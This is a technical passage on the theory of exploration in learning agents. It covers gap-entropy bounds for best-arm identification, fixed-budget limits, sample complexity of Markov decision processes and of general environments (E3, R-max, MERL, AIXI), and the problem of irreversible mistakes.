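The entropy term comes from dividing the allowed error probability δ among groups of rivals. An agent that eliminates the rivals group by group, starting with the most distant, might throw out the best strategy by mistake at any step. Each group r therefore gets its own error probability δᵣ, and these must add up to at most δ. Eliminating group r takes about Hᵣ · ln(1/δᵣ) trials, where Hᵣ is that group's part of H, so raising δᵣ slightly saves trials at a rate of Hᵣ/δᵣ. The total number of trials is smallest when this rate is equal for all groups. That gives δᵣ = δ · pᵣ, where pᵣ = Hᵣ/H, so groups with a larger Hᵣ get a larger share of δ. Substituting this into the total gives exactly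 H · (ln(1/δ) + Ent).

In the 86-style example, each of the four groups contributes a quarter of H, so each gets an allowance of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The entropy is ln 4 = 1.39, and the amount of feedback needed is on the scale of 1,600 × (3.00 + 1.39), or about 7,000. Without the entropy it would be 1,600 × 3.00, or about 4,800. The lower figure would apply if the same H came from a single group, such as four rivals with a gap of 0.05 or 256 rivals with a gap of 0.4.

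The calculation explains the formula but doesn't prove that every method needs that much feedback. *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification* (Chen, Li and Qiao, 2016) came close to proving this. Its lower bound held only for methods that never need more feedback when a bad strategy is removed, and only for gaps that were exact powers of two. The bound on the feedback its algorithm needed had an extra factor in one term.

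Two papers proved the full conjecture in September 2026: *A Positive Resolution of the Gap-Entropy Conjecture* (Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto, 2026) and *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (Yao, Zhao and Zhou, 2026). According to Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out most of the mathematical derivations and wrote a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean verified. Aronow and colleagues also used language models to suggest arguments.

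Both lower bounds assume that results are normally distributed with variance 1, and both apply to the amount of feedback needed, averaged over every way of labelling the strategies. Without the averaging, a method could do well in one environment by happening to check the right strategy first.

The two proofs of the lower bound share a central idea, which resembles the windows argument behind Farrell's result. If an agent spends little on a group with gaps near 2⁻ʳ, it must often reject a strategy from that group after roughly 4ʳ trials. Now imagine a world where that strategy is actually tied for best. The results of so few trials would look similar there, so the agent would still reject it at about the same point with some minimum probability. Both papers construct a single tied world that serves for all the groups. Rejections after very different numbers of trials are mutually exclusive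 events, so their probabilities in that world cannot add up to more than 1. If αᵣ is the average number of trials per strategy in group r, in units of 4ʳ, Aronow and colleagues get

Σ exp(−8αᵣ) ≤ 1.

If all d groups have the same α, α must be at least ln(d)/8. This minimum, the entropy term, applies to every strategy in every group and rises with the number of groups.

The conjecture also concerned whether one method could attain the bound in every environment. The lower bound allows a different method to be designed for each environment, as long as that method remains reliable in the others. A real agent has to use one method without knowing the gaps. Both papers construct such a method, and the feedback it needs exceeds the bound only by a term of order ln ln(1/Δ₂)/Δ₂², where Δ₂ is again the gap to the closest rival. Farrell found the same extra term for two strategies. For the 86 styles,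 it adds about 700 to the scale of 7,000.

The method is hard to design because the ideal allowance for a group depends on its share of H, which the agent doesn't know. Aronow and colleagues have the agent guess a budget and give each round of elimination an allowance proportional to the fraction of the budget that the round uses. The agent can calculate this fraction from the number of strategies remaining and the accuracy it is aiming for. If the budget turns out to be too small, the agent discards its results and starts again with a budget a hundred times larger. Yao and colleagues use a similar scheme in which the budget doubles. The upper bound of Aronow and colleagues also covers yes-or-no results like the assistant's.

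The figure of 7,000 gives only a rough scale for the number of trials needed. Yao and colleagues give an explicit lower bound of H times the larger of 2 · kl and Ent/4, where kl is the 2.65 threshold. For the 86 gaps and results with variance 1, the confidence part gives about 8,500 trials and the entropy part about 550, so the bound doesn't depend on the entropy in this example.

More generally, Ent can exceed ln(1/δ) only if there are more than 1/δ groups. At δ = 5% that means more than 20 groups, with gaps that differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands. With 20 groups or fewer, the entropy at most doubles the formula, and the theorem's unspecified constants could hide a factor of two. The result is most useful for showing that an agent that doesn't know the gaps needs very little feedback beyond H · ln(1/δ), even when it has a huge number of strategies.

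### Answering after a fixed number of trials

So far, the agent could continue until it was sure. Often it instead has a budget of T trials and must answer when they run out. It then tries to minimize its error probability, but it can no longer guarantee a particular value, because that depends on the gaps between the strategies, which it doesn't know.

For a sensible method, the error probability falls exponentially with the budget T, roughly as exp(−T/h), where h depends on the method and the environment, and a smaller h is better. Qin (2022), in *Open Problem: Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, asked whether each environment has a best possible h that a single method can attain across all environments. Track-and-Stop settles the corresponding question for agents that choose when to stop. With a fixed budget, the answer was known to be yes for two strategies with normally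 distributed results and known variances, where the best method fixes each strategy's share of the budget in advance.

Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proved that the answer is no for three or more strategies. The proof covers normal results, yes-or-no results and other standard one-parameter families. The comparison is with an imaginary agent that knows all the rates, sets its shares in the best way for them and never adjusts them. For every real method, there is some environment where it needs at least

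1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j − 1))², summed from j = 3 to K,

times as large a budget to reach the same very small error probability. The factor is 1.17 for three strategies and about 3.3 for 86, and it grows like log K. Rémy Degenne had proved a similar result in 2023, but for normal results it applied only to more than about 380 billion strategies.

The proof uses a base world and a set of alternatives that differ in which strategy is best and which strategies need the most trials. With a large budget, errors are rare, and the ones that matter occur when the results in an alternative happen to look like those of the base world. The agent then divides its trials as it would in the base world, and no single division suits all the alternatives. Unlike an agent that chooses when to stop, an agent with a fixed budget can't run more trials when its results are ambiguous.

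The loss is limited. Successive Rejects, a method that drops the worst-looking strategy after each phase, has an error of order exp(−T/(H₂ log K)), up to a constant in the exponent, where H₂ is closely related to H and equals 800 for the 86 styles. Goldberger notes that earlier work had shown this guarantee to be about the best possible in the worst case. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, a 2026 paper, finds that the two settings differ by at most logarithmic factors.

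Goldberger's result answers Qin's question for any class of methods that includes those with fixed shares. Qin had suspected that such a class was too broad and proposed considering only methods that never do worse than equal sampling. Most fixed-share methods don't meet that condition, so the proof doesn't rule out a best possible h within the narrower class.

Qin also asked whether that class includes any method other than equal sampling. Goldberger reports that Imbens and colleagues found one in 2025 for three or more strategies whose results are normally distributed with equal variance. It drops strategies as it goes and does better than equal sampling. With two strategies and yes-or-no results, any method that improves on equal sampling in one environment does worse in another.

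## Strategies made of many successive choices

In the examples so far, a strategy was a single repeated choice, and results for one strategy carried no information about the others. Many tasks require a series of choices instead. An example is a lock that opens only after the correct sequence of 20 presses, each on button 0 or button 1. The reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't.

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible codes, so an agent that learns only whether the lock opened has that many strategies to tell apart. Every wrong code has a gap of 1, so the hardness H is 1,048,575. The feedback has no noise, so one attempt is enough to test a code. Even so, an agent that never repeats a code needs about 524,000 attempts on average, and about 996,000 to have a 95% chance of finding the right one. Each additional press would double these figures.

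### Recognising intermediate states

Suppose the lock now has a display that shows how many presses have been correct so far, and a wrong press jams the lock until the attempt ends. If the agent presses 0 first and the lock jams, it has ruled out all 524,288 codes that begin with 0. Next time it presses 1 and moves on to the second press. The agent corrects one press after each failed attempt, so it opens the lock in 11 attempts on average and 21 at most.

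The display helps because many codes pass through the same positions. What the agent learns about the fifth press applies to every code that starts with the correct four.

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, A actions and a horizon of L steps. At each step, the agent sees the current state s and chooses an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 and moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action (in some other environments, they depend on the whole history). An episode is one run of L steps, after which the agent starts again. The lock has 21 states (20 positions and "jammed"), two actions and a horizon of 20.

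An agent that knows r and P can calculate the best strategy without any more feedback by working backwards from the end. If V_h(s) is the most reward it can expect from state s with h steps left, then V₀(s) = 0 and

V_h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{h−1}(s′) ].

So the agent only has to learn a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. The lock's table has 42 entries. With 100 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to each state, but the table has only 200 entries.

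### Why random exploration fails

Seeing the states doesn't help an agent that explores by pressing buttons at random, because each attempt still opens the lock with probability 1/2²⁰.

A common method usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. On the lock, this is no better than pressing buttons at random, because no action looks better than another until the agent gets its first reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar lock to prove that this method can't find a good strategy quickly in some environments. In that version, every wrong action sends the agent back to the start. With two buttons and 20 positions, an agent pressing at random would need about 2.1 million presses on average to reach the end.

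The agent needs to return deliberately to the furthest point it knows how to reach and try something new there. Random pressing rarely gets that far, because the agent would have to repeat all the earlier correct presses by luck.

### E3 and R-max

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) presented the first method for general MDPs with a guarantee that holds after a finite amount of experience. Earlier guarantees, such as the one for the Q-learning algorithm, held only in the limit where the agent visits every state infinitely often.

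Their method is called E3, for "explicit explore or exploit". In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there. After enough visits it counts the state as known, meaning its estimates for that state are accurate. It then plans with a model that contains the known states and one extra state that represents all the others. From a known state it calculates two plans, one that earns the most reward within the known states and one that is most likely to reach an unknown one. The agent follows the first plan if it is nearly as good as the best possible strategy, and the second otherwise.

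One of these two plans always works. Suppose the best strategy overall earns α more than any plan that stays in the known region. Then at least α of its expected reward must come from runs that leave the region. If no run can earn more than G, the strategy must leave the region with probability at least α/G. With α = 0.5 and G = 20, that probability is at least 2.5% per run.

The basic version of E3 needs to know how much reward the best strategy earns, so that it can tell when to stop exploring. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, replaced the two plans with a single optimistic one:

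1. Start with a model in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state where the maximum reward continues.
2. Calculate the best strategy for this model and follow it.
3. Record the reward and the next state after each action.
4. Once an action has had enough trials in a given state, replace its imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies, and plan again.

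One trial of each entry is enough because the lock never behaves randomly. At first, the model predicts the maximum reward for both buttons. Suppose the agent presses 0 and the lock jams. The model still predicts reward for pressing buttons while the lock is jammed, so the agent tries both and gets nothing. It now expects nothing from a jammed lock, so it presses 1 on the next attempt.

R-max also tries the wrong button at positions where its first guess was right, because it assigns a higher value to an untried button than to a familiar one. It therefore fails 19 or 20 times, about twice as often as an agent that knows how the lock works. But lengthening the code by one press adds only one more failure for R-max, while it would double the number of failures for random exploration.

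Optimism works in general because the model never underestimates what a strategy can earn, apart from small estimation errors. The predicted earnings of the agent's plan are therefore at least as high as what the best strategy really earns. The prediction can be too high only on runs that reach an untested entry. If such runs are rare, the agent earns close to the maximum. If they are common, the agent soon collects new data on untested entries, which it can do only a limited number of times because the table is finite.

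Both methods assume that the agent recognises each state and can return to it as often as necessary, so mistakes must be reversible. With R-max, the agent must also know the maximum reward in advance, although Brafman and Tennenholtz believed this requirement could be removed.

### How much feedback an MDP requires

The guarantees for E3 and R-max are polynomial in the size of the problem, but the powers are high. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, found the correct powers for the worst case. Ignoring logarithms, the number of episodes an agent needs to find a strategy within ε of the best is of order

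S·A·L³/ε².

Here the reward is at most 1 per step, ε refers to the total reward over an episode, and the probabilities P may differ from step to step. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues had already proved a matching lower bound, using an environment that shows where each factor comes from.

One version has 18 states, two actions and 20 steps. The agent begins in a waiting state and can leave at any of five moments. It then moves through a tree of 15 states to one of eight endpoints, where it chooses one of the two actions. It then enters either a good state or a bad one and stays there. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step for the last 11 steps, and the bad state gives no reward.

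Every combination of moment, endpoint and action leads to the good state half the time, except that one may do so 59% of the time. Choosing that one earns an extra unit of reward per episode, so with a tolerance of ε = 0.5, the agent has to find it if it exists.

There are 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 combinations, and each episode tests one, so the task is a bandit problem with 80 strategies. Each episode provides about 0.0168 of evidence, measured as the KL divergence between 50% and 59%. At δ = 5%, the agent needs evidence of about 2.89 for each combination, slightly more than the usual 2.65 because the agent can't favour all 80 combinations at once when none is special. Gathering that much evidence takes about 172 episodes per combination, or 13,800 in total.

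In larger versions, the numbers of endpoints, actions and moments grow in proportion to S, A and L, so the number of combinations is proportional to S·A·L. The good state gives reward for a number of steps proportional to L, so an advantage of ε in total reward requires a difference in probability of only about ε/L. Detecting a difference that small takes about L²/ε² trials. Multiplying this by the number of combinations gives a total of about S·A·L³/ε² trials.

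A rough calculation from the agent's side gives the same powers. Suppose the agent tries every action in every state n times at each step of the episode, which takes about S·A·n episodes. If the future reward after a given step has variance v, the error in its estimate is about √(v/n). These variances can't all be large, because they add up to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most of order L². The sum of the errors is largest when each variance is about L, and it is then L·√(L/n). Setting this equal to ε gives n = L³/ε².

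Only one factor of S appears, even though each entry has S possible next states to estimate, because the agent needs only the average future reward after each action, a single number, rather than an accurate estimate of every probability in the table. Earlier proofs required enough data to estimate more of the table, and Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement. The guarantee for a well-known method from 2017 included an extra term of order S²·A·L³/ε, which is about 10 million episodes in the 18-state example, compared with 1.15 million for the main term.

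Even the figure of 1.15 million shows only how the requirement grows, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. An agent that knew the layout of this environment could test all 80 combinations equally often and succeed with about 71,000 episodes. The general lower bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, which has a constant of 1/3,456, gives only about 1,000 episodes here. Under R-max's original formula, an agent would need about 190 trillion trials of each entry before counting it as known.

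### Why the power of L varies

Published results differ in the exponent of L because they count different things. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a main term that doesn't contain L. The table leaves out logarithms and smaller terms.

| Source | Unit counted | Probabilities within an episode | Maximum reward | Rate |
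|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | episodes | may change | 1 per step | S·A·L³/ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues | steps | may change | 1 per step | S·A·L⁴/ε² |
| Darwiche Domingues and colleagues | episodes | fixed | 1 per step | S·A·L²/ε² |
| Zhou and colleagues | episodes | fixed | 1 per episode | S·A/ε² |

If the probabilities stay fixed during an episode, the agent can pool its observations from different steps, which reduces the feedback it needs by a factor of L. In the 18-state example, when the agent leaves would no longer matter, so there would be 16 combinations instead of 80. If the total reward can't exceed 1, a tolerance of ε is a larger fraction of what the agent can earn, which accounts for the other factor of L².

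A long task isn't necessarily hard to learn if its probabilities are fixed and its total reward is limited. But Zhou and colleagues' bound has a second term of order S⁸·A³/ε. With 18 states and two actions, this term is larger than the first unless ε is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Regret bounds depend on the same conventions. After n episodes, the worst-case regret is of order √(S·A·L³·n) when the probabilities may change. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the lower bound with L² in place of L³ because it counts steps instead of episodes.

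Until recently, the best methods exceeded this regret by logarithmic factors. The bonus they added to each uncertain entry, to keep their estimates optimistic throughout, was larger than necessary. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, let the logarithmic part of the bonus shrink as the agent gains experience. Their agent sometimes underestimates a state, but they proved that these errors add little regret, and that for large enough n its expected regret is within a constant factor of the lower bound.

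Like optimism, posterior sampling comes close to the worst-case rate. The agent draws a random model from its current beliefs before each episode and follows the best strategy for that model. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed probabilities, the method's regret matches that rate up to logarithmic factors when averaged over the agent's initial beliefs.

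### When there are too many states to revisit

All these bounds grow with S, so they are useful only if the agent can visit its states repeatedly. In a conversation, the state includes everything both sides have written, and a long conversation almost never recurs word for word. Most entries in a table of such states would have at most one visit.

Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the lower bound for problems without helpful structure. With total reward between 0 and 1, the amount of feedback an agent needs in the worst case is at least of order

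min(A^L, number of strategies, S·A)/ε².

The bound holds even if the agent can try any action in any state on demand. A different simple method nearly matches each of the three terms, ignoring logarithms and powers of L. The agent can try every strategy on its list about 1/ε² times. It can learn the table, as R-max does. Or it can choose all its actions at random and judge each strategy by the episodes in which the actions matched it. The actions in an episode match a given strategy with probability 1/A^L, so about A^L/ε² episodes give every strategy enough matches to be judged.

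With this random method, the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies, because the same episodes can be used to evaluate all of them. For a single choice among ten actions, comparing a million strategies takes on the order of 10 × ln(1,000,000)/ε², or 138/ε² episodes. But each further choice multiplies the number of episodes by ten. An assistant that picks one of five kinds of reply in each of ten turns has 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, possible sequences.

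When S is too large to help, the agent therefore needs a short task, a short list of strategies or some assumption that lets it apply experience from one state to another. One common assumption is that rewards and probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. For this case, Steier gives a rate of d³·L⁴/ε², which doesn't depend on the number of states. Steier warns that the guarantee doesn't carry over to arbitrary features from a deep network, because the linear assumption may be false for them.

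A simple environment can still require a lot of feedback if the agent has no way to use that simplicity. Li constructs environments where one fixed sample of states would cover everything any strategy reaches, yet an agent that starts with only a list of strategies still needs an amount of feedback exponential in L.

The agent can avoid this problem with richer feedback. Suppose it can ask an expert how much reward would follow from any action if the expert then took over. If the expert's strategy is on the agent's list, the amount of feedback the agent needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies on the list and with powers of A and L.

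### Hidden states

If someone covers the lock's display, the lock still has 21 states and two actions, but the agent can't see which state it is in and is back to searching a million codes. Kearns and Singh noted this limit on their result, which assumes that the agent observes the state.

The agent always knows what it has pressed, so it could treat its record of past presses as the state. But there are 2²⁰ − 1 possible records before the final press, so the table would have about two million entries. A method that guarantees success in every environment with hidden states must also work on this lock, so the feedback it needs in the worst case grows at least as fast as 2^L.

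Noise makes the search even longer. Suppose the correct code opens the lock 60% of the time, every other code opens it 50% of the time, and the agent doesn't know these rates. As with Mannor and Tsitsiklis's coins, the agent needs at least about 130 attempts for each wrong code at δ = 5%, or 136 million in total.

The problem can be much easier when the state is only partly hidden. If the original, noiseless lock shows after every fifth press whether all the presses so far were correct, the agent can solve each block of five separately. Each block has 32 possibilities, so the agent needs at most 125 attempts. If the lock shows this only after every tenth press, the maximum rises to 2,047. The maximum number of attempts grows exponentially with the longest stretch of choices that the agent has to get right before it receives any useful feedback.

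## An environment drawn from a list of possibilities

The lock with the covered display takes about half a million attempts on average because any of a million codes could be the right one. If the agent has a list of ten codes that includes the right one, it opens the lock within ten attempts, even though it still can't see its state. A short list of possible environments can therefore make up for hidden states.

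*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proved a general version of this. The environment may be noisy, and what it does next may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent only needs to know that its environment is one of N candidates, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward for every action and history.

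Suppose an assistant works for one client for many years. The client's reaction to each report may depend on all the earlier reports, so the assistant can't learn a table of states as it would for a Markov decision process. But the assistant has ten detailed theories of how the client behaves, and one of them is true.

### Discounting

The assistant's work never restarts, so there are no episodes to set the horizon. Lattimore and colleagues instead give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a strategy is the average of

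r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon and plays the role of L. With γ = 0.9 it is 10. Each reward is between 0 and 1, so values are between 0 and 10, and a tolerance of ε = 1 is a tenth of the maximum. A reward 44 steps away has a weight of only about 1%.

### How MERL works

The method is called MERL, for "maximum exploration reinforcement learning". It repeats these steps:

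1. For each surviving candidate, work out the strategy that would be best if that candidate were true.
2. Among these strategies, find the one whose value over the next d steps is most in dispute, and the two survivors that disagree most about it.
3. If they differ by more than ε/4, follow that strategy for d steps and compare the reward received with both predictions. Discard a candidate once its cumulative error is too large.
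4. Otherwise, take one step of the strategy that is best for the first survivor on the list.

The number of steps, d, is ln(8/((1 − γ)ε))/(1 − γ), or about 44 in the example.

An error is positive if the reward falls on the other candidate's side of the prediction, and negative if it falls on the opposite side. MERL multiplies each error by 1 − γ to keep it between −1 and 1. After n tests, it discards a candidate whose total error is at least √(2n · ln(n/δ₁)). Here δ₁ is a small part of the error probability δ. For ten candidates and δ = 5%, δ₁ is about 0.00001.

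The true candidate's errors average zero, so its total probably never reaches the threshold. While it remains on the list, its prediction lies between the highest and lowest predictions, so at least one of those two is wrong by at least half the difference between them. Errors that large eventually add up to more than the noise.

Suppose one theory predicts a value of 7 for some strategy, another predicts 3, and the first is right. The second theory's total grows by 0.4 per test on average, so MERL discards it after a little over 200 tests. If the predictions differed by only 0.25, the smallest difference MERL investigates, discarding the second theory would take more than 70,000 tests, or over three million steps.

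The proof is harder than this example suggests, because the agent can't tell which of the two predictions was wrong in a given test. A false theory may be right about many strategies, and tests of those strategies lower its average error.

Once all the remaining candidates give roughly the same value for each candidate's best strategy, the agent can safely use any of those strategies. It may never find out which candidate is true.

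### How the number of mistakes scales

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which MERL is more than ε below the best strategy is at most of order

N/(ε²(1 − γ)³),

times logarithmic factors. This is a mistake count. Ruling out a candidate takes about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) tests, there are N candidates, and each test lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the tolerance is a fixed fraction of the maximum value, ε grows with the horizon, and doubling the horizon only doubles the bound.

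For some lists, no method can do much better. Lattimore and colleagues describe a list of candidate environments with N actions, where a different action is slightly better in each candidate. This is essentially the bandit problem of Mannor and Tsitsiklis, and it gives a lower bound of order N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln(1/δ).

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) introduced BayesExp, which narrowed the remaining gap. BayesExp tests all the surviving candidates together and uses every observation, whereas MERL compares two at a time and uses only rewards. The upper bound for BayesExp is within one logarithmic factor of a stronger lower bound, which has ln(N/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

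### Why the bound is not a forecast

The constants in these theorems are too large for the bounds to predict how long a real system would take to learn. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) gives a much simpler guarantee for noiseless candidates. Its agent follows the most optimistic candidate until an observation contradicts it, which can happen at most N − 1 times. The table compares the results for ten candidates with γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and, where there is noise, δ = 5%.

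| Calculation | Steps worse than ε below the best |
|---|---|
| N/(ε²(1 − γ)³), with no constants or logarithms | 10,000 |
| Guarantee for MERL | about 11 trillion |
| Guarantee for BayesExp | about 180 million |
| Guarantee for noiseless candidates | 207 |

The guarantees for MERL and BayesExp cover the same problem and scale in nearly the same way, but they differ by a factor of about 60,000. Most of this difference comes from the proofs. MERL's bound contains a factor of 2¹⁶, while the corresponding factor for BayesExp is 416, which Lattimore and Hutter say they could reduce to about 200. More than four-fifths of MERL's bound allows for steps on which the agent is already using a good strategy but is likely to start another test soon, which lowers its expected reward.

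The bounds also cover the hardest possible list of candidates, but Lattimore and Hutter show that BayesExp learns faster when the candidates are easy to tell apart. In one bandit example, its guarantee is 4 · ln(N/δ²) times a sum of 1/Δ² terms, like the hardness H. With ten candidates, gaps of 0.2, a tolerance of 0.1 and no weight on future rewards, this is about 7,500 steps, compared with 4 million from the general formula.

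A real system could also take longer than the bound. The guarantee assumes that the true environment is on the list, and if it isn't, MERL may discard every candidate. The bound doesn't include computing time, which can grow exponentially with the horizon. With two actions, there are about 18 trillion possible action sequences over 44 steps.

### Infinite lists

The list may also be infinite. Suppose the assistant has ten answer styles, and each may satisfy any share of users from 0% to 100%. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in any strategy's value after any history. With γ = 0.9, two environments are at most 1 apart if no style's satisfaction rate differs by more than 10 percentage points.

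Five intervals of width 0.2 cover all the possible rates for each style, so 5¹⁰ groups, or about 9.8 million, cover every possible environment for ten styles. Such a set of groups is called a cover. MERL can treat each group as one candidate, using the error of the group's best-fitting member, and discard the whole group if that error is too large. The number of groups then replaces N in the bound, and the guaranteed tolerance becomes 2ε. If the list is compact, a finite cover exists for every tolerance, so the bound is finite.

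This bound can be far too high. A bandit method needs feedback in proportion to the number of styles, here ten, because each trial of a style gives evidence about millions of groups at once. For Markov decision processes, Lattimore and colleagues note that a natural cover gives a bound exponential in the number of states, although the true dependence is at most quadratic.

Sunehag and Hutter avoid some of this waste by building environments out of "laws", each of which predicts part of what the agent will observe. For example, 40 laws about 20 yes-or-no features can describe about a million noiseless environments. Each failed prediction rules out a law and every environment that contains it, so the agent can be wrong at most 20 times instead of about a million.

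If the list is not compact, there is in general no finite bound. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example with two actions. The first gives a small, steady reward. The second gives nothing at first, but in candidate k it leads to a higher reward if the agent takes it many times in a row after step k. There is a candidate for every k, and one more in which the higher reward never becomes available. No finite number of groups can cover this list, because two candidates with very different values of k make very different predictions about the second action between those two steps. However many times the agent has tried the second action without getting the higher reward, the action may still lead to it later.

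### Every computable environment

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, assumes only that some computer program can simulate its environment. It gives every computable environment an initial probability, higher for simpler environments, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward given its observations. AIXI is not computable (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

The list of all computable environments is not compact, and no method has a finite mistake bound that covers all of it. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short proof for agents that are deterministic programs, using an environment that runs a copy of the agent's program and rewards every action except the one the agent is about to take. This environment is computable because the agent is. The agent never receives any reward, although another strategy would earn the maximum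 at every step.

They also proved that no deterministic strategy, computable or not, eventually becomes and stays near-optimal in every computable environment, under any computable discounting rule. Suppose "up" pays ½ and "down" pays nothing. An agent that learns to do well here must at some point stop making long runs of "down". In a second environment, a long run of "down" after that point makes further "down" moves pay 1. The agent gets the same feedback in both environments, so it acts the same way and never finds this reward. Its value in the second environment stays below the best by at least a quarter of the maximum.

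An agent can get around this proof by exploring at random. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 14 times in the first million steps and 28 times in the first trillion. It never stops exploring, but the reward it loses to exploration per step approaches zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces an agent that explores at random, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In any computable environment, its value approaches the best strategy's value with probability 1, as long as its horizon stays bounded.

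This guarantee has no rate, so the agent may take any amount of time to get within a given tolerance. The agent is also not computable, and Cohen and colleagues note that no computable agent can have this guarantee. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved a weaker version for posterior sampling, in which the expected shortfall goes to zero. They consider a concrete rate "likely impossible" for such large classes of environments.

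AIXI has neither guarantee. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, because the expected gain from exploring no longer outweighs the reward it would give up. If the environment changes after that, AIXI may never detect that a better strategy has become available.

### Mistakes can come late

The bound limits only the number of mistakes, so they can come late even when the list is finite. Suppose two of the assistant's theories make identical predictions until the client's firm changes owners in its third year. The assistant cannot tell them apart before then. MERL will use a strategy that works under both and start testing them only when the change is less than d steps away.

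Lattimore and Hutter's lower bound for BayesExp uses a list of environments that require repeated exploration. One action always gives a reward of ½, and the other gives a reward of 1 slightly more or slightly less than half the time. The better action changes once, at the end of a different period in each candidate environment. At the start of every period, the agent has to test the uncertain action again, about ln(N/δ)/ε² times. The periods can be any length, so with ten candidates and periods of a million steps, the agent may still have something to learn at around step nine million.

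A long run of good results doesn't show that the agent has finished learning, because it can still make mistakes as long as two candidate environments that haven't been ruled out disagree about some later stage. With a finite list, the agent almost certainly stops making mistakes eventually. In the infinite example, where a better reward may become available at any step, it must keep testing forever.

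### A ruined agent can count as near-optimal

The mistake count compares the agent with the best strategy available from its present situation. If the assistant offends the client so badly that the client leaves for good, every later strategy earns nothing, so nothing the assistant does from then on counts as a mistake.

Lattimore and colleagues point out that for some lists, an agent minimises its mistake count by going straight into a trap, a situation it can't leave and in which good reward is no longer attainable. MERL doesn't do this, so it makes more mistakes on such lists. They regard this as a failure of the criterion, not of MERL. The same problem affects mistake bounds for Markov decision processes that contain traps.

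Sunehag and Hutter describe an environment in which one of two actions leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to the minimum reward forever. The agent cannot know which is which before it chooses. If it picks at random, it makes at most one mistake, but it has a 50% chance of receiving the minimum reward forever.

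## Environments with irreversible mistakes

Sunehag and Hutter's agent had to choose blindly between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

In the bandit problems, learning took a long time because each trial gave little evidence. Here the agent learns everything from a single trial of either action, but that trial may be an irreversible mistake.

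When mistakes are irreversible, no method can guarantee a small loss. Suppose one action leads permanently to Heaven, where the reward is 1 per step, and the other leads permanently to Hell, where the reward is 0. If the agent first chooses action 1 with probability p, then over T steps it loses (1 − p)·T on average if action 1 leads to Heaven, and p·T if action 2 does. The two losses add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. This holds for every agent, because it has to fix p before it has any feedback.

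Adding a safe option doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent has a safe action that always gives a reward of ½ and one untried action that leads to either Heaven or Hell. The agent loses T/2 if it never tries an action that leads to Heaven, or if it immediately tries one that leads to Hell. No matter when it tries the action, its losses in the two possible worlds add up to about T/2, so at least one of them is about T/4 or more.

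### The usual ways out

Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent is reset after each attempt. In the lock example, every attempt started from the same position, whatever had gone wrong before. This assumption doesn't hold for a surgical robot, which can't start again with the same patient after a mistake.

Another approach, used in E3 and R-max, is to assume that the agent can recover from any error. A variant, used in MERL, instead counts mistakes by comparing the agent only with the best it can still do.

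Some researchers tell the agent in advance exactly which actions cause disaster, or give it one completely safe strategy. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) lets the agent abstain from acting when an input looks unfamiliar. Abstaining then serves as a known safe action, but a robot in the middle of an operation may not have one.

The agent's remaining option is to ask a mentor (a person or system) what to do in the current situation. If the mentor knows which action leads to Heaven, one answer solves the problem.

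A method that assumes mistakes can be undone can be dangerous in an environment where some can't. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that methods with low regret across sufficiently general environments without traps eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Training in a simulator helps only if the simulator reproduces the real traps.

### Agents that try everything

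The asymptotically optimal agents of the previous section eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation they have reached, in every computable environment, even if mistakes are irreversible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that any agent with this guarantee will eventually meet disaster if disaster remains possible.

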